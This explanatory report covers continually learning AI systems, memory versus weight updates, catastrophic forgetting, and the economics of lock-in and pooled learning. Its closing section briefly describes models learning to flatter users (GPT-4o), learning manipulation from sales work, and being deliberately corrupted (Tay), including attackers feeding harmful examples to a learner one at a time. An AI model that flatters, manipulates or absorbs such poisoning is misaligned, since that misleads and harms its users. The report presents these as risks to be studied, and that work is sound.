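# Corporate incentives and the public release of AI systems that keep learning from their users

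## What is a continually learning AI system, and which kinds can people use today?

A continually learning AI system changes in lasting ways in response to what it encounters during use. Most AI models on sale do not do this. A company finishes training a model, tests it and then sells access to it, and every customer uses the same unchanged model. The company may use what it learns from those customers to develop its next model.

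Several companies want to shorten or eliminate that wait, and parts of the idea are already in ordinary products, where they are usually called "memory". A common definition of continual learning covers both a chatbot that keeps a note of its user's home town and a model that retrains overnight on millions of users' conversations. What a company gains from such a system, and what could go wrong with it, depend on which kind it is selling.

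### From training to release

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on large language models, which are networks of simple numerical units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network turns inputs into useful outputs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment.

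Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of research on continual learning, divide training into three stages. It begins with pre-training, in which the model works through a huge body of books, websites and papers and at every point has to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). For a passage of T tokens, training tries to make this quantity small:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

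P is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so the formula is an average penalty for bad guesses. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. After pre-training, the model can continue a text but is poor at following requests, so fine-tuning applies the same kind of penalty to pairs of instructions and good answers. The last stage, alignment, uses people's judgements of the model's answers to adjust the weights toward responses that people prefer and away from harmful ones.

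The company then tests the model and releases it as a frozen model, meaning that its weights no longer change. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's account of the field, explains that telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change its weights. The article describes this as a good thing for now, because malicious users could easily corrupt a model that updated on every reaction.

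### Catastrophic forgetting

A company can keep training a model after releasing it, but the new training can damage what the model already does well. Many of the same weights serve both French and tax law, for example, so an adjustment that improves one may make the other worse. Researchers call the severe form of this catastrophic forgetting, which Chen and colleagues define as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. People also forget skills they stop using, such as calculus, but they do so gradually. Researchers first saw catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer, and it still occurs in large ones.

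A model that keeps learning can lose its good conduct as well as its knowledge. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model's learned refusal of harmful requests is stored in the same weights as everything else, with nothing to protect it.

Backward transfer is a standard measure of forgetting in a model trained on a series of tasks. For each task, researchers take the model's accuracy at the end of the series and subtract its accuracy right after it trained on that task, then average the differences. A negative result means that, on average, training on later tasks lowered accuracy on earlier ones.

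Engineers have only partial remedies. They can mix old training examples in with the new ones, but this requires storing the old examples and dealing with privacy questions if they came from people. They can penalise changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Or they can leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which produces an adapter about the size of a short phone video. Adapters work well for modest adjustments but poorly for large new skills.

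Companies can update a model's weights in stages, though they have to keep checking what each update broke. Chen and colleagues describe a branch of work called continual pre-training, which trains an existing checkpoint on new text because starting again costs so much. So Transformer goes too far when it also says that updating a model means retraining it on everything it already learned plus the new material.

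### What counts as continual learning

In a series of essays on continual learning and AI safety, Subramani and co-authors (2026) call an AI agent a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment, while people are using it. "Agent" here means a model together with the software that lets it carry out tasks. The definition is deliberately broad. To be good at continual learning, an agent must also gain useful knowledge and abilities efficiently from its updates and keep those it already had.

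Their definition does not require the weights to change. An agent has five parts that can carry a lasting update:

- its weights;
- its context, meaning the text in front of the model when it produces an answer, which can persist if nobody clears the session;
- its memory, meaning stored notes or past conversations that the system reads back into the context later;
- the surrounding software, often called a scaffold, which decides when to call the model, what to show it and how to split up a task;
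- its tools, such as a search function or a program that the agent wrote last week and kept.

Some writers use a narrower definition. Transformer counts only changes to a model's weights as learning, and compares a chatbot with memory to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. By that definition hardly anyone has used a continually learning AI system, whereas by the broad one everyone who has left ChatGPT's memory switched on is using one now. The broad definition is more useful for thinking about companies' incentives, because a customer who returns to a product that has adapted to her may neither know nor care whether the adaptation is stored in a database or in the model's weights. But it covers very different systems, so it needs further distinctions.

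### Three distinctions

One essay in the series by Subramani and co-authors, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways in which continually learning agents differ, each a matter of degree.

Learning can be individual or pooled. Individual learning changes the system only for the person or firm it came from. Pooled learning uses many users' interactions to update one model that the company serves to all of them, so what one customer types may later affect the responses another receives.

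An update can also be bounded, meaning that it can move the system only a limited distance from the version the company tested, or unbounded. Limiting how far each round of training moves the system does not limit how far it moves in total. PPO, a common method in the alignment stage, compares the probability that the new model gives to an answer with the probability that the old model gave it, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. But the next round starts from the new model, so if the band allows a rise of 20% each time, ten rounds in the same direction can multiply an answer's probability by about six.

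Finally, updates can be legible, like a note in plain English that people can read and edit, or opaque, like most changes to a model's weights. Researchers may find ways to interpret some of those changes. An update can also be opaque without changing the weights. For instance, a method called Cartridges compresses a set of documents into the numerical form that a model uses internally, which people cannot read, and loads the result when needed. Even notes in plain English become impractical to read when they run to a million words.

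According to the essay, nearly all of the risks it discusses are much worse when updates are both unbounded and opaque, and worse still when many copies of a model share those updates. Four examples show how much real systems can differ in these respects.

| Case | What changes | Individual or pooled | Bounded or unbounded | Legible or opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A saved preference ("use metric units") | Memory | Individual | Tightly bounded | Legible |
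| A notes file that a coding agent keeps for a project | Memory | Individual, or shared within a team | Mostly bounded, less so as the file grows | Legible |
| A private adapter for one law firm | Extra weights | Individual | In between | Opaque |
| A shared model retrained on everyone's chats | The model's own weights | Pooled | Unbounded, unless the company sets a limit | Opaque |

The saved preference is little cause for concern, because the user can delete it and get the tested model back. The notes file works the same way but can do more, because an agent writes much of it and reads it before each new piece of work. A mistaken lesson ("the tests in this folder always fail, ignore them") would keep shaping the agent's behaviour until somebody noticed the line. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* notes that several agents can work from one file in Anthropic's coding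 agent Claude Code. When they do, one agent's mistake reaches the others.

The adapter is harder to classify. Removing it restores the original model exactly, but the change it makes can still be large. While it is attached, the firm's lawyers are using a system the developer never tested, and nobody can read the adapter to see what it has learned. Only the shared model puts all of its users in this position at once. The company cannot remove one bad lesson from it by deleting a line. It can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but that also removes the good lessons learned since then.

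### Retraining every few months, and retraining every few hours

Companies already collect conversations and use some of them to train later models, so a chat from January may well influence a model released in June. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has argued that models already learn continuously, in the sense that a better one comes out every few months. There is no clear line between this kind of regular replacement and continual learning.

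A company could retrain its model on users' chats every quarter, month, week or night. The process is the same in kind at each frequency. Users talk to a model with fixed weights, and the company periodically replaces those weights with a new set. A system looks more like a continual learner as its updates become more frequent, each update draws on fewer conversations, and a larger share of what it encounters changes it.

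The interval between updates still matters in practice, mainly because it determines how long people have to examine each version. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has updated the weights of its Composer model from users' work as often as every five hours. At that pace, a company would release more than 400 versions in ninety days, compared with one on a quarterly schedule.

### What people can use in late 2026

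The large companies' consumer products learn mainly by keeping notes. Hornstein writes in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT keeps details about its users and what they look up, and that Claude Code has an "auto memory" that takes notes on a user's preferences and feedback. Transformer describes Claude's similar chat memory as a separate database that the model can consult much as it would an attached file. In the terms set out above, these forms of learning are individual, fairly bounded and, to the extent that users can see the stored text, legible.

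Businesses can also pay to change a model's weights. Vertex AI, Google's platform for building commercial AI applications, lets customers make LoRA adapters for its Gemini models. This becomes continual learning only if the customer keeps retraining the adapter on data from its use; training it once just customises the model.

A group of young companies sells that repetition or some substitute for it. Gradient Flow's *Continual Learning Is Arriving in Pieces*, a 2026 newsletter issue, counts more than 20 startups built around some version of the idea. Trajectory, a firm of 18 people, is among those that sell it most directly. Its customers connect an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and train further) to their working software and collect data on how well it does, and Trajectory's platform retrains the model on the results. Inc. Russia reports that the legal-AI company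 Harvey uses the platform to train models in the finer points of contract analysis, and Trajectory's founders insist that people stay in control of the process.

According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram trains existing models on a customer's own information, and its research with Harvey combines knowledge stored in weights with structured notes and document search. Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026) describes software that learns how an organisation works and rewrites employees' prompts before they reach the large model, which stays unchanged. These firms mostly offer individual learning in the sense used here, where the "individual" is one corporate client.

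No company seems to have offered a general-purpose model whose weights change through ordinary use for sale by early December 2026. Tech.eu wrote that month that the reasoning models enterprises use do not continuously learn from what their staff know, although the article was about a company selling a product meant to fix this. It is hard to prove that no such model is on sale, because a developer could retrain a chatbot on last week's conversations without announcing it, and customers would have trouble telling.

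Laboratory work is further along, though not as far as some headlines suggest. Google's Titans design attaches a small module to a large frozen model, and the module updates its own weights when it receives unexpected input. A later Google project, Nested Learning, updates different parts of one network at different speeds, so some weights change immediately while others hold steady. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". Google had tried it only on models hundreds of times smaller than its commercial ones.

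In November 2026 researchers from Illinois and five other American universities posted a preprint in which an open-weight model edited some of its own 27 billion weights. The best edit raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session started from the original weights, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), so the gains did not build on one another and the model was not learning continually.

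Gradient Flow expects the field to go on splitting in this way. Saved memories, revised instructions and tested changes with a person approving them are cheap and easy to undo, and many teams will adopt them without using the words "continual learning". Routine changes to weights ask for much more trust, and the newsletter's guess is that they will take hold first in high-volume work with clear feedback. (Serving every customer a separate set of weights also costs money.)

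### Are notes enough?

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in December 2025 that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Whether he was right depends on whether a frozen model with good notes and a long context is enough, or whether the weights have to change. People have debated this for well over a year.

Mowshowitz wrote in February 2026 that he expected skills (files of saved instructions) and context to solve most of the continual learning problem and to be good enough within the year. He also sees a practical drawback to training lessons into a model's weights. When a better model arrives, the customer must repeat the training or keep using the old model, whereas a text file can be reused with the new one.

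Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, changed his mind after using Claude Opus 4.6 that same month. When he gave it a complex project, the agent searched his earlier projects, found a problem that a data-preparation step had caused two months before, and planned around it. An engineer learns such lessons over weeks on the job, and Ball saw no reason to deny that the agent was learning.

Samuel Hammond argues that as a model works through its context, it builds up a store of intermediate numbers that makes it behave as if its weights had changed, even though they haven't. He sees little to gain from going beyond this as long as companies keep releasing better base models every few months. But he only partly supports the case for notes, since he also expects developers to find ways of compressing that temporary store into small, checkable changes to the weights.

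The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He thinks an AI video editor should, after six months on the job, understand a channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. In June 2025, his median estimate for when AI would meet that standard was 2032. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, doubts that a model could make open-ended scientific progress over long periods without changing its weights. For example, if a model's training texts all predated modern physics, putting modern textbooks into its context would help it look things up, but training it on them seems far more likely to give it a physicist's understanding.

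In *why we need continual learning*, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz also argues that continual learning is needed for knowledge too tacit to put into words and for security work, where an opponent keeps adapting. As an investor, the firm has reasons to want this to be true. The independent writer Gwern similarly thinks, in *guardian angel*, that frozen models with clever prompts will never make good personal assistants.

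Mowshowitz and Patel could both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Mowshowitz asks whether AI without weight updates could still transform the economy, and says it could. Patel asks whether such AI could replace an experienced employee.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a paper from researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, compared eight ways of updating one small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B. Some changed only text, and others changed the model's weights. In one test, the model had to learn three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, answering questions about finance, and biology. A method called GEPA, which rewrites the model's instructions, improved the finance results by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain when the biology stage began. Catastrophic forgetting can therefore happen when a system updates only its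 text, as well as when it updates its weights. The best method in this test retrained the weights while keeping the model close to its own earlier answers, and it was the only one that finished no worse than it started on all three subjects.

The researchers also tested the methods on facts that had changed on Wikipedia, with mixed results. GEPA learned the new facts better than any other method, but its score on facts that had not changed fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The weight-based method that had won the earlier test did even worse on the unchanged facts, where its score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Reinforcement learning, which changes weights by rewarding correct answers, did well on this test but badly at predicting share prices from company filings, where the signal is faint and rewards are often misleading.

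Notes did better in the test closest to office work, a chain of linked tasks in an email program. A running playbook of advice raised a larger model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the small model's success rate on chains of that length from zero to 40.0%, with the help of examples from a stronger model.

The researchers conclude that prompts alone fall short in most settings and that no single method is best in all of them. The first conclusion may not hold for more capable models. Qwen3-8B is much smaller than the model that impressed Ball, and the researchers ran it with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The ability to make good use of notes might improve with size. The second conclusion looks more reliable, and people who build these systems seem to agree with it. Dan Biderman of Engram, interviewed in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual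 Learning*, says that the hard task is to work out which knowledge a model must internalise and which can stay outside it. *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, another essay in the series by Subramani and co-authors, likewise predicts that future systems will keep some memories as text and distil others into weights.

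## What would a company gain by letting its model learn from users?

Dwarkesh Patel set out most of the commercial case for continual learning in August 2026, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He expects customers to find it hard to leave a model that has learned their work. He also expects the company with the best model to pull further ahead, because heavier use will improve its model faster than its rivals'. Companies would then feel pressure to release their strongest models sooner. They might offer discounts to customers who let the model train on their work, and keep the best models from customers who refuse.

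All of these are forecasts, and they depend on two different advantages. The first is lock-in, which comes from individual learning. The model becomes more useful to an existing customer, who would lose that improvement by leaving. The second is scale, which comes from pooled learning and makes the model more useful to everyone, including people who have never tried it. A company can have one without the other. Keeping a separate adapter for each client makes clients reluctant to leave but gives the company nothing extra to offer new ones. If the company instead pools everything into one shared model, it has a better product to sell, but clients can move to an equally good rival without losing anything. Patel admits that he glosses over the difference. He thinks pooling may be the harder technical problem and expects engineers to solve it in time.

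### Lock-in

Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, how AI companies would make money when their products are so alike. Amodei compared them to cloud providers, which earn high margins on similar services. Patel argues that cloud margins are high because moving from one cloud to another is slow and expensive, whereas he can start a piece of software with OpenAI's Codex and finish it with Claude Code. If the model improved from session to session, changing supplier would be like firing an employee who has spent months learning the business and training a new one from scratch. The supplier could then charge much more.

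An invented example gives an idea of the amounts. Suppose that what a model has learned about one customer's work is worth this much to her each month:

$$L(t) = V(1 - e^{-kt})$$

Here t is the number of months she has used the model, V is the most its learning can be worth to her (100 dollars a month), and k is the speed of learning (0.3 a month). The learned value is 26 dollars a month after one month and 83 dollars after six, and then rises slowly towards 100.

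After six months she considers a rival model that is just as good but knows nothing about her. If she moves, she starts out 83 dollars a month worse off. The gap shrinks as the rival learns, and her total loss over all later months is

$$\int_0^\infty V e^{-ks}\,(1 - e^{-1.8})\,ds = \frac{V}{k}\,(1 - e^{-1.8}) \approx 278 \text{ dollars}$$

Her supplier can charge her up to that much more than the rival before she would do better to leave. If she looks only one year ahead, that works out to about 22.50 dollars a month.

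Most of the cost of leaving builds up early. Leaving would cost her 86 dollars after one month, 324 dollars after a year, and never more than 333 dollars. A supplier can therefore get most of the lock-in by keeping a customer for a few months, unless her work keeps changing and gives the model more to learn.

The result also depends on what the rival can do and what she can take with her.

| Situation after six months | Cost of moving |
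|---|---|
| The rival learns at the same speed and nothing moves with her | 278 dollars |
| The rival learns twice as fast | 112 dollars |
| She can move notes that carry four-fifths of the learned value | 56 dollars |
| The rival learns twice as fast and she can move the notes | Less than 1 dollar |

A rival could instead attract her with a better model. If that model, before learning anything from her, were worth 30 dollars a month more to her than her current one, she would recover what she lost by switching in about eight and a half months. But she would gain nothing if her old supplier caught up before then. Lock-in from learning could therefore stop customers from switching whenever another company's model is slightly better for a short time, as many of them do now.

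The example also suggests that a supplier has a commercial reason to prefer that its model learn through trained weights rather than text notes, or to make the notes hard to export. Notes are the easiest form of learning for people to read, but they are also the easiest to move to another supplier, because they work with any model and trained weights do not.

Patel expects businesses to see the danger of lock-in and try to avoid it, but they may have no attractive alternative if the only way to do so is to give up a model that improves with use.

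Private weights would probably reach large organisations first, because a company runs a set of weights efficiently only when many requests use it at the same time. By Patel's rough estimate, a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous outputs to use the hardware fully, and a private copy for one person could be a hundred or more times less efficient. This applies if each customer needs a full set of changed weights; small adapters would avoid much of the inefficiency. The customer in the example, whose model can learn at most 100 dollars' worth a month, would more likely get notes than private weights.

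### A better model for everyone

Pooled learning could bring a different gain. According to Patel, the company with the best model attracts more people and harder work, gets more feedback from them, and uses it to improve the model further. Some lessons clearly suit pooling. In *Continual Learning*, a talk at an event run by the venture firm Sequoia Capital, Arjun Karanam, a co-founder of the start-up Trajectory, gives the example of a model that keeps failing to use some tool. Every user has the same problem, so the fix belongs in the shared model. But if one user never wants the system to hand work to a second agent, that preference belongs in her own context. This distinction holds even though Karanam sells software for continual learning and has an interest in its success.

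Eight months before his predictions, Patel expected much less from this gain. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that he did not expect runaway gains for the first company to make progress on continual learning. He thought its first version would be partial and that other labs would work out how it was done and improve on it. He also expected diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal on the job, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth was unlikely to meet anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. Companies had claimed such self-reinforcing gains before, from chat users' engagement and from synthetic data, yet competition had become fiercer.

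The two pieces can be partly reconciled, since the earlier one is about the slow approach to continual learning and the later one is about a world that has it. But diminishing returns would matter in both situations, and the August predictions do not account for them. Patel suggested in December that performance might follow a power law in the number of copies at work, which would mean that each tenfold increase in use brings the same proportional improvement. If every tenfold increase cut errors by 20%, a company with ten times its rival's use would make 20% fewer errors, but a company with twice its rival's use would make only about 6.5% fewer. The market leader would have an advantage, but rivals could still overcome it.

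Both kinds of learning create pressure to release models sooner. Patel points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it publicly only in June. If models learned mainly from use, Anthropic would lose those four months, and a competitor with a weaker model could spend them improving it on real work. Diminishing returns make the delay less serious, because a latecomer can quickly learn the lessons that matter most.

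They have the opposite effect on lock-in. In the invented example, a customer who spent those four months with a competitor would already lose about 233 of a possible 333 dollars by leaving it. So even a company that never pooled its users' data would have a reason to hurry.

### The theory of data-enabled learning

Before chatbots became popular, economists were already studying products that improve with use. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model an established firm and a newcomer that compete on price over successive periods. They call learning from all users' pooled data "across-user" and learning from an individual user's data "within-user".

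In their model, a firm's product has a stand-alone value s and a learned value f(N). N counts the periods in which the firm has already served customers, and f rises with N until the firm has learned all it can. With pooled learning, everybody buys from whichever firm offers the better deal. The newcomer wins if its stand-alone value exceeds the established firm's by at least Δ, which can be written as

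$$\Delta = (1-\delta)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\delta^{j}\,\big[f_I(N_I+j) - f_E(N_E+j)\big]$$

I stands for the incumbent (the established firm) and E for the entrant (the newcomer). The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a dollar in the next period is worth today. Δ is an average of the gap in learned value over all future periods, with nearer periods counting for more. The calculation assumes, for each firm, that it keeps winning customers and learning from them.

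A firm can therefore start with less data and still win. Suppose the established firm has learned all it can, and its learning is worth 10 dollars to each customer each period. The newcomer starts at zero but has a better algorithm, so its learned value rises by 3 dollars a period until it reaches 15. If δ is 0.9, Δ is about −1.06, and the newcomer wins even if the two products are otherwise identical. At first it has to sell below cost to make up for having learned less, but it can afford to because of its later profits.

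The same condition decides the winner whether learning is individual or pooled, but Hagiu and Wright find that the winner earns more when learning is pooled. Individual learning ties customers to a firm, and far-sighted customers anticipate this. They know that every period they spend with the leading firm makes their alternative worse, so they demand a lower price at the start to compensate. When learning is pooled, no single customer's choice affects the outcome, so nobody has a reason to ask for compensation. If customers do not look ahead, individual learning is just as profitable as pooled learning.

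Lock-in would therefore be most profitable with customers who don't anticipate it. A bank negotiating a contract for thousands of employees will probably ask what it would cost to switch providers in three years, but someone who leaves a chatbot's memory on probably won't.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, as the leading firm learns, its competitor stops trying to win customers with low prices. The leader can then keep the added value for itself, and customers may even end up worse off. This result depends on simple assumptions about competition, and Hagiu and Wright say that customers might share in the benefit in a more general model.

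A company is in the strongest position when its product both adapts to each user and pools what it learns from all of them. A customer who will be tied to a product wants the one that other people will also choose, because their use will improve it for her later. Hagiu and Wright think Google's search engine probably benefits from this even though it is free and anyone can use Bing instead. Similarly, when a product improves while people are using it, the established firm can win because everyone expects it to, even when the newcomer would have created more value. A continually learning model that both adapted to each user and pooled their lessons would have all of these features.

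However, in *Data-enabled learning*, an article for the economics consultancy Oxera, Hagiu and Wright judge that network effects based on data are usually weaker than ordinary ones, such as those of a telephone network, and less likely to lock customers in.

### When does a lead in data last?

The value of more data depends on the product. In another Oxera article, *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright compare smart thermostats with driver-assistance systems. A thermostat quickly learns when its owner likes the house warm, and more data then adds little. Nest made the first smart thermostat and now faces strong competition from ecobee and Honeywell. A driver-assistance system such as Mobileye's may become 90% accurate with a moderate amount of data, but the remaining errors can kill people. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.99% takes far more driving data, but is also much more valuable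 because it may determine whether the system can be widely used.

How long a large user base gives a company an advantage depends on the task. A chatbot can learn a user's preferred tone in a few conversations, and a competitor's chatbot can do the same. But an agent that fails at one task in ten needs a person to check all its work, while one that fails at one in ten thousand might not. If the last errors come from rare situations that a company can find only by serving many customers, a large user base could stay valuable for a long time.

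Data also goes out of date. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models a company whose stock of useful data grows with the number of tokens it serves and loses value as users' requests change. If the stock lost 10% of its value every month, a company with steady use could never hold more than about ten months' worth of data, and a newcomer with the same use would reach 72% of that level in a year. According to the paper, the market could settle into stable competition among a few firms or tip towards a single winner, depending on whether the feedback between use and quality exceeds a certain threshold.

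A rival may also find a way to do without the data. Speech-recognition software used to need training on each user's voice, and the market leader, Dragon, became more accurate the longer someone used it. Researchers then used existing recordings to train systems that could understand new speakers with little or no additional training. Hagiu and Wright expect the same in other fields where algorithms improve fundamentally. This could easily happen with language models, since a new base model might already do well what an older one had spent a year learning from its customers.

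Some writers doubt that user data protects AI companies at all. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, points out that developers can buy training data or get it free, and that start-ups have outcompeted technology giants that had far more users. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) says there is little empirical evidence for network effects from data. It also objects to the word "barrier", because it sees a firm that uses data to improve its product or cut its prices as simply competing. However, Hagiu and Wright cite work by Schaefer and colleagues (2018), who found that search results improve with more data on earlier searches and that personal data is particularly valuable.

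Continual learning would weaken the argument that developers can buy the data they need, because the most useful data might come only from a product in use. Years ago, the start-up x.ai (unrelated to Elon Musk's company) faced this problem with its agent for arranging meetings by email. Google had enormous numbers of emails and calendar entries, but x.ai's founder said Google had no relevant data, because none of it showed how people reply to an AI agent. *Layered Data Layered Power* (2026) argues more generally that market power increasingly comes from controlling how future data arises and who can use it, and less from owning a large stock of data.

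### Discounts and refusals

If use improves the model, a customer is worth more to the company than what she pays. Patel expects companies to subsidise people and businesses that let the model train on their sessions, especially when the work is difficult and economically valuable, much as Google gives away its search engine. He also thinks companies may withhold their best models from any business that refuses.

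The theory supports the first of these predictions. In Hagiu and Wright's model, firms sell below cost to win customers they can learn from, and the firm with more left to learn can justify a larger discount. How long a low price lasts could depend on the kind of learning. With pooled learning, the company gets data that will help it sell to other people, so the discount could last as long as the data stays useful. If the model instead learns about each customer individually, the company offers the discount so that the customer will come to depend on the product, and it would have a strong incentive to raise the price later. A customer offered a low price would therefore benefit from asking which kind of learning the discount is meant to support.

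Lock-in can affect prices even when the model itself does not learn. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a developer that supplies a model to another company, which adapts it for its own users. As that company's staff gain experience with the model, further work on it becomes cheaper, but later a competing developer enters the market. If experience brings only small savings, the first developer charges a high fee, shares its technical information freely and accepts that the customer will leave. If the savings are larger, it keeps the high fee but shares less, because openness would also help the customer adapt the competitor's model. If the savings are largest, it cuts its fee at the start so that the customer uses the model heavily and later finds it better to stay. Xu and colleagues also find that the first developer has more trouble keeping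 a customer that can apply its experience to the competitor's model. A model that itself learned from use would give the customer another reason to stay.

Refusing customers who will not share their data is a riskier tactic. If three companies sell models of similar quality, a bank that will not share its data can buy from one that does not require it. Refusal works only if the company is clearly ahead or all the leading companies make the same demand. Many firms that build products on AI models could not agree even if they wanted to, because their contracts with their own customers limit the use of data for training.

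### How easily do customers switch now?

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can send requests to many companies' models and switch between them with little technical work. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that use of a new model there rises quickly and stabilizes within weeks, and that apps commonly use several models at once. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and found frequent turnover among the leading models. A growing share of firms in their data use more than one model, but most concentrate their use on one. The researchers think that firms using several models are mostly experimenting and do not rely on several for long. This is promising for a company hoping to sell individual learning, because a model can learn most about a firm that gives it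 most of the work.

Customers also respond to large differences in price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites an estimate that closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. They cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, against $0.23 for open models that achieved about 90% of the closed models' performance. By July 2026 the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had 23% of the traffic, although their use was still growing in absolute terms. The two percentages do not cover exactly the same companies, but that probably does not explain such a large change.

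*State of AI* (2026), a 100-trillion-token study conducted with OpenRouter, concludes that overall demand responds weakly to price and that many users will pay extra for quality or stability. OpenRouter sells access to many models and benefits if customers think the differences between them matter. Demirer and colleagues estimate a somewhat stronger short-run response, with a 1% price cut raising use by slightly more than 1%. Given either finding, a company might be able to charge more for a model that is better at a customer's own work.

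OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about large organisations. In *The AI boom is following a familiar script*, the consultancy Fideres describes how a business gradually connects a model to its other software, fine-tunes it and designs its procedures around it, until a competitor has to be dramatically better to justify a move. Fideres adds that AI tools could also weaken this lock-in. In a 2024 lecture, *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu asked how easily a firm could move from ChatGPT Enterprise to Claude when its customised model improves as employees use it and its data stays out of the general product.

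Suppliers would welcome some lock-in because competitors may soon undercut them. In a 2026 version of their paper, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold, and that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model may have only months before someone sells something similar for much less. A competitor can match the model's general ability, but would find it harder to match what the model has learned from two years inside a particular customer's business.

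### How firms resist, and what start-ups sell them

A firm can protect itself by using several suppliers. Xu and colleagues give the example of Cursor, which combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools. A firm can also use an open-weight model, which no supplier can take away or make more expensive, although the firm may still pay someone to run it. By August 2026 people had published more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. In July a coalition of model developers, cloud firms and open-source organisations argued in an open letter that open weights help customers avoid lock-in and keep control of the knowledge they build up. Many signatories have a stake in the argument because they sell services that depend on open models.

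Several start-ups offer this independence as a product. At Sequoia's "Own Your Intelligence" event, Karanam said that every company should own its "experience layer". He advised companies to get used to running open-weight models, so that they can own the weights and keep improving them, and to record everything their agents do, including users' corrections. His advice is a sales pitch to firms worried about the lock-in that Patel predicts, because he sells a remedy for it.

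Owning the weights solves only part of the problem, because the firm cannot transfer them to a different family of models. The records of past work and the tests the firm uses to judge a model are easier to reuse, so they may be more valuable to own. The firm could also end up depending on the start-up's training software instead of the large developer's model.

Start-ups have arguments for continual learning besides independence. The strongest, according to the newsletter Gradient Flow, is easier maintenance. Today someone has to fix each of an agent's mistakes by hand, and similar mistakes often recur. Continual learning could turn each failure into a test, a better instruction or new training data. It could also save money, because a system that has absorbed a firm's documents need not reprocess them at the start of every session. Several start-ups are betting that a small model with such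 experience can beat a much larger one at a narrow task. Gradient Flow lists customer support, law, finance, healthcare administration and programming as early markets, because tasks in these fields recur and the results are fairly easy to judge.

A firm that keeps all of its learning to itself also misses what a shared model could learn from everyone else. That may be a small loss for a law firm with unusual clients and thousands of its own contracts. A small business with ordinary needs might gain far more from other people's experience than from its own, and would find it harder to turn down a cheap model that asked for its data in return. Karanam says that Trajectory can avoid training directly on customers' data by generating artificial examples and checking that they resemble the real ones. He gave no results in the talk, but if the method works well, a supplier could pool some of the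 lessons from customers' conversations without pooling the conversations themselves.

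## Why have companies mostly sold frozen models, and what could change that?

A developer could train its model every night on the day's chats and serve the new version in the morning, but the large developers have mostly chosen to sell frozen models that save notes.

Moveworks' *Continuous Learning*, a help page for an AI assistant that companies give their employees, lists seven reasons not to train on users live, including leaks of private data and the cost of computing. Moveworks builds on other companies' models, such as GPT-4o, so its reasons are not necessarily those of OpenAI or Google, but they would face most of the same problems.

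### Bad lessons and private data

A conversation rarely shows what the model should have done. A user who stops replying may have got what she wanted or given up. Subramani and co-authors point out that training on every experience can damage a model's existing abilities as easily as it adds new ones, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger models forget more. Even an improvement can disrupt a business that has built its procedures around the model's old behaviour. Moveworks therefore doesn't replace a model until it has tested the newer version extensively and can tell customers what will change.

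The developer also loses control over what the model learns. Before release, its staff choose the training material and can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but after release the model learns from whatever work people give it. A model that learns from sales work may learn to manipulate people. Some users will teach it bad behaviour on purpose, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, and others will do so by accident, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o learned to flatter people. According to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an attacker could feed harmful examples to a continual learner one at a time. These examples would be harder to catch than in an ordinary fine-tuning service, where the customer submits the whole dataset at once and the company can filter it.

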